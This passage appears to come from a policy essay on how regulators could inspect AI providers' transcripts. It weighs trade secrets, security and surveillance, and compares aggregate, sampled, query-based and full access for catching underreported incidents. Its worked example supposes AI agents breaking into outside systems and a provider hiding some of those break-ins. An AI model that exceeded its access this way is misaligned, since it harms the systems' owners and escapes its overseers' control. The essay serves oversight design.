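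*Trade secrets* are a better reason for caution with these records. A transcript can show how a company tests its models, which tools it gives them and what its unreleased models can do. Having outsiders read the records at the company's offices reduces most of this risk. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI checked their report before publication, so competitors learned only what was in the published version. A company could call an embarrassing fact a trade secret, so an independent person, such as a judge or a regulator's lawyer, should settle disputes over redactions.

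Security is another reason to keep the records in one place. Transcripts of break-ins can contain working attacks and stolen passwords, and every copy gives thieves another target. The Decoder reported that when journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect its access to powerful models, a Commission spokesperson gave no specifics. An overseer who reads the records on the company's computers doesn't need to store a copy. The published report can wait until the victims have fixed the weaknesses, provided the regulator sets a deadline.

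*State surveillance* is harder to prevent. A government with a searchable collection of chatbot conversations could look for protesters or undocumented migrants. Article 75a allows the AI Office to use what it collects under that article only for the purposes of the AI Act, but a future government could change the law. It is safer if the regulator can only run approved queries, which are listed publicly, and never holds the conversations. The police could still go to the company with a warrant, and only deleting the conversations would fully prevent that. Overseers should therefore ask companies to keep mainly evaluation transcripts and records from high-risk systems for a long time, and be more cautious about private chats.

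### What each kind of access can verify

Suppose a provider reports that its agents broke into outside systems in 10 of last year's 100 million sessions, but the true number is 50. The table shows what an overseer could find out with each kind of access.

| Access | What the overseer does | What it can verify | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate results | Reads the provider's figures | Whether the figures add up and agree with earlier ones | The other 40 break-ins |
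| Sampled transcripts | Reads 100,000 randomly chosen sessions | How often common problems occur, and whether the provider labels them correctly | Probably all 50 break-ins |
| Supervised queries | Searches all 100 million sessions for unexpected connections and reads the 3,000 matches | The number of break-ins, by the overseer's own definition | Break-ins that left no such trace; often, their causes |
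| Full access | Follows any lead through transcripts, training records and staff interviews | How a particular break-in happened and, with luck, why | Whatever nobody recorded |

A sample of 100,000 sessions has only about a 5% chance of containing any of the 50 break-ins. If it contains none, the overseer can't tell whether the provider's figure of 10 is correct. The 20 million conversations in the copyright case would be far better for estimating how common a problem is. But if OpenAI had 40 billion conversations in all, any particular one would have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being in the sample.

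Supervised queries would be the best form of routine access for most regulators, as long as regulators can read the transcripts that match a query. The queries cover every session, but the overseer reads very few private ones. Full access makes more sense after a serious incident, when the overseer needs to know the cause and can limit the search to one model and a few months. Few regulators could make good use of full access all year round.

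A query can still find only the sessions that are in the collection it searches. To check for missing sessions, an auditor could open ordinary customer accounts and have the provider's agent visit a test website 100 times, then search the logs for those visits. If the provider's copy lacked a random 5% of all sessions, the auditor would have only a 0.6% chance of finding all 100. The check would not expose a provider that had removed only the break-ins. It also would not work for internal evaluations, because an outsider can't open an account there. For those, the auditor would have to compare the transcripts with records of computing time and network traffic, and preferably with logs from the systems the agents had entered.
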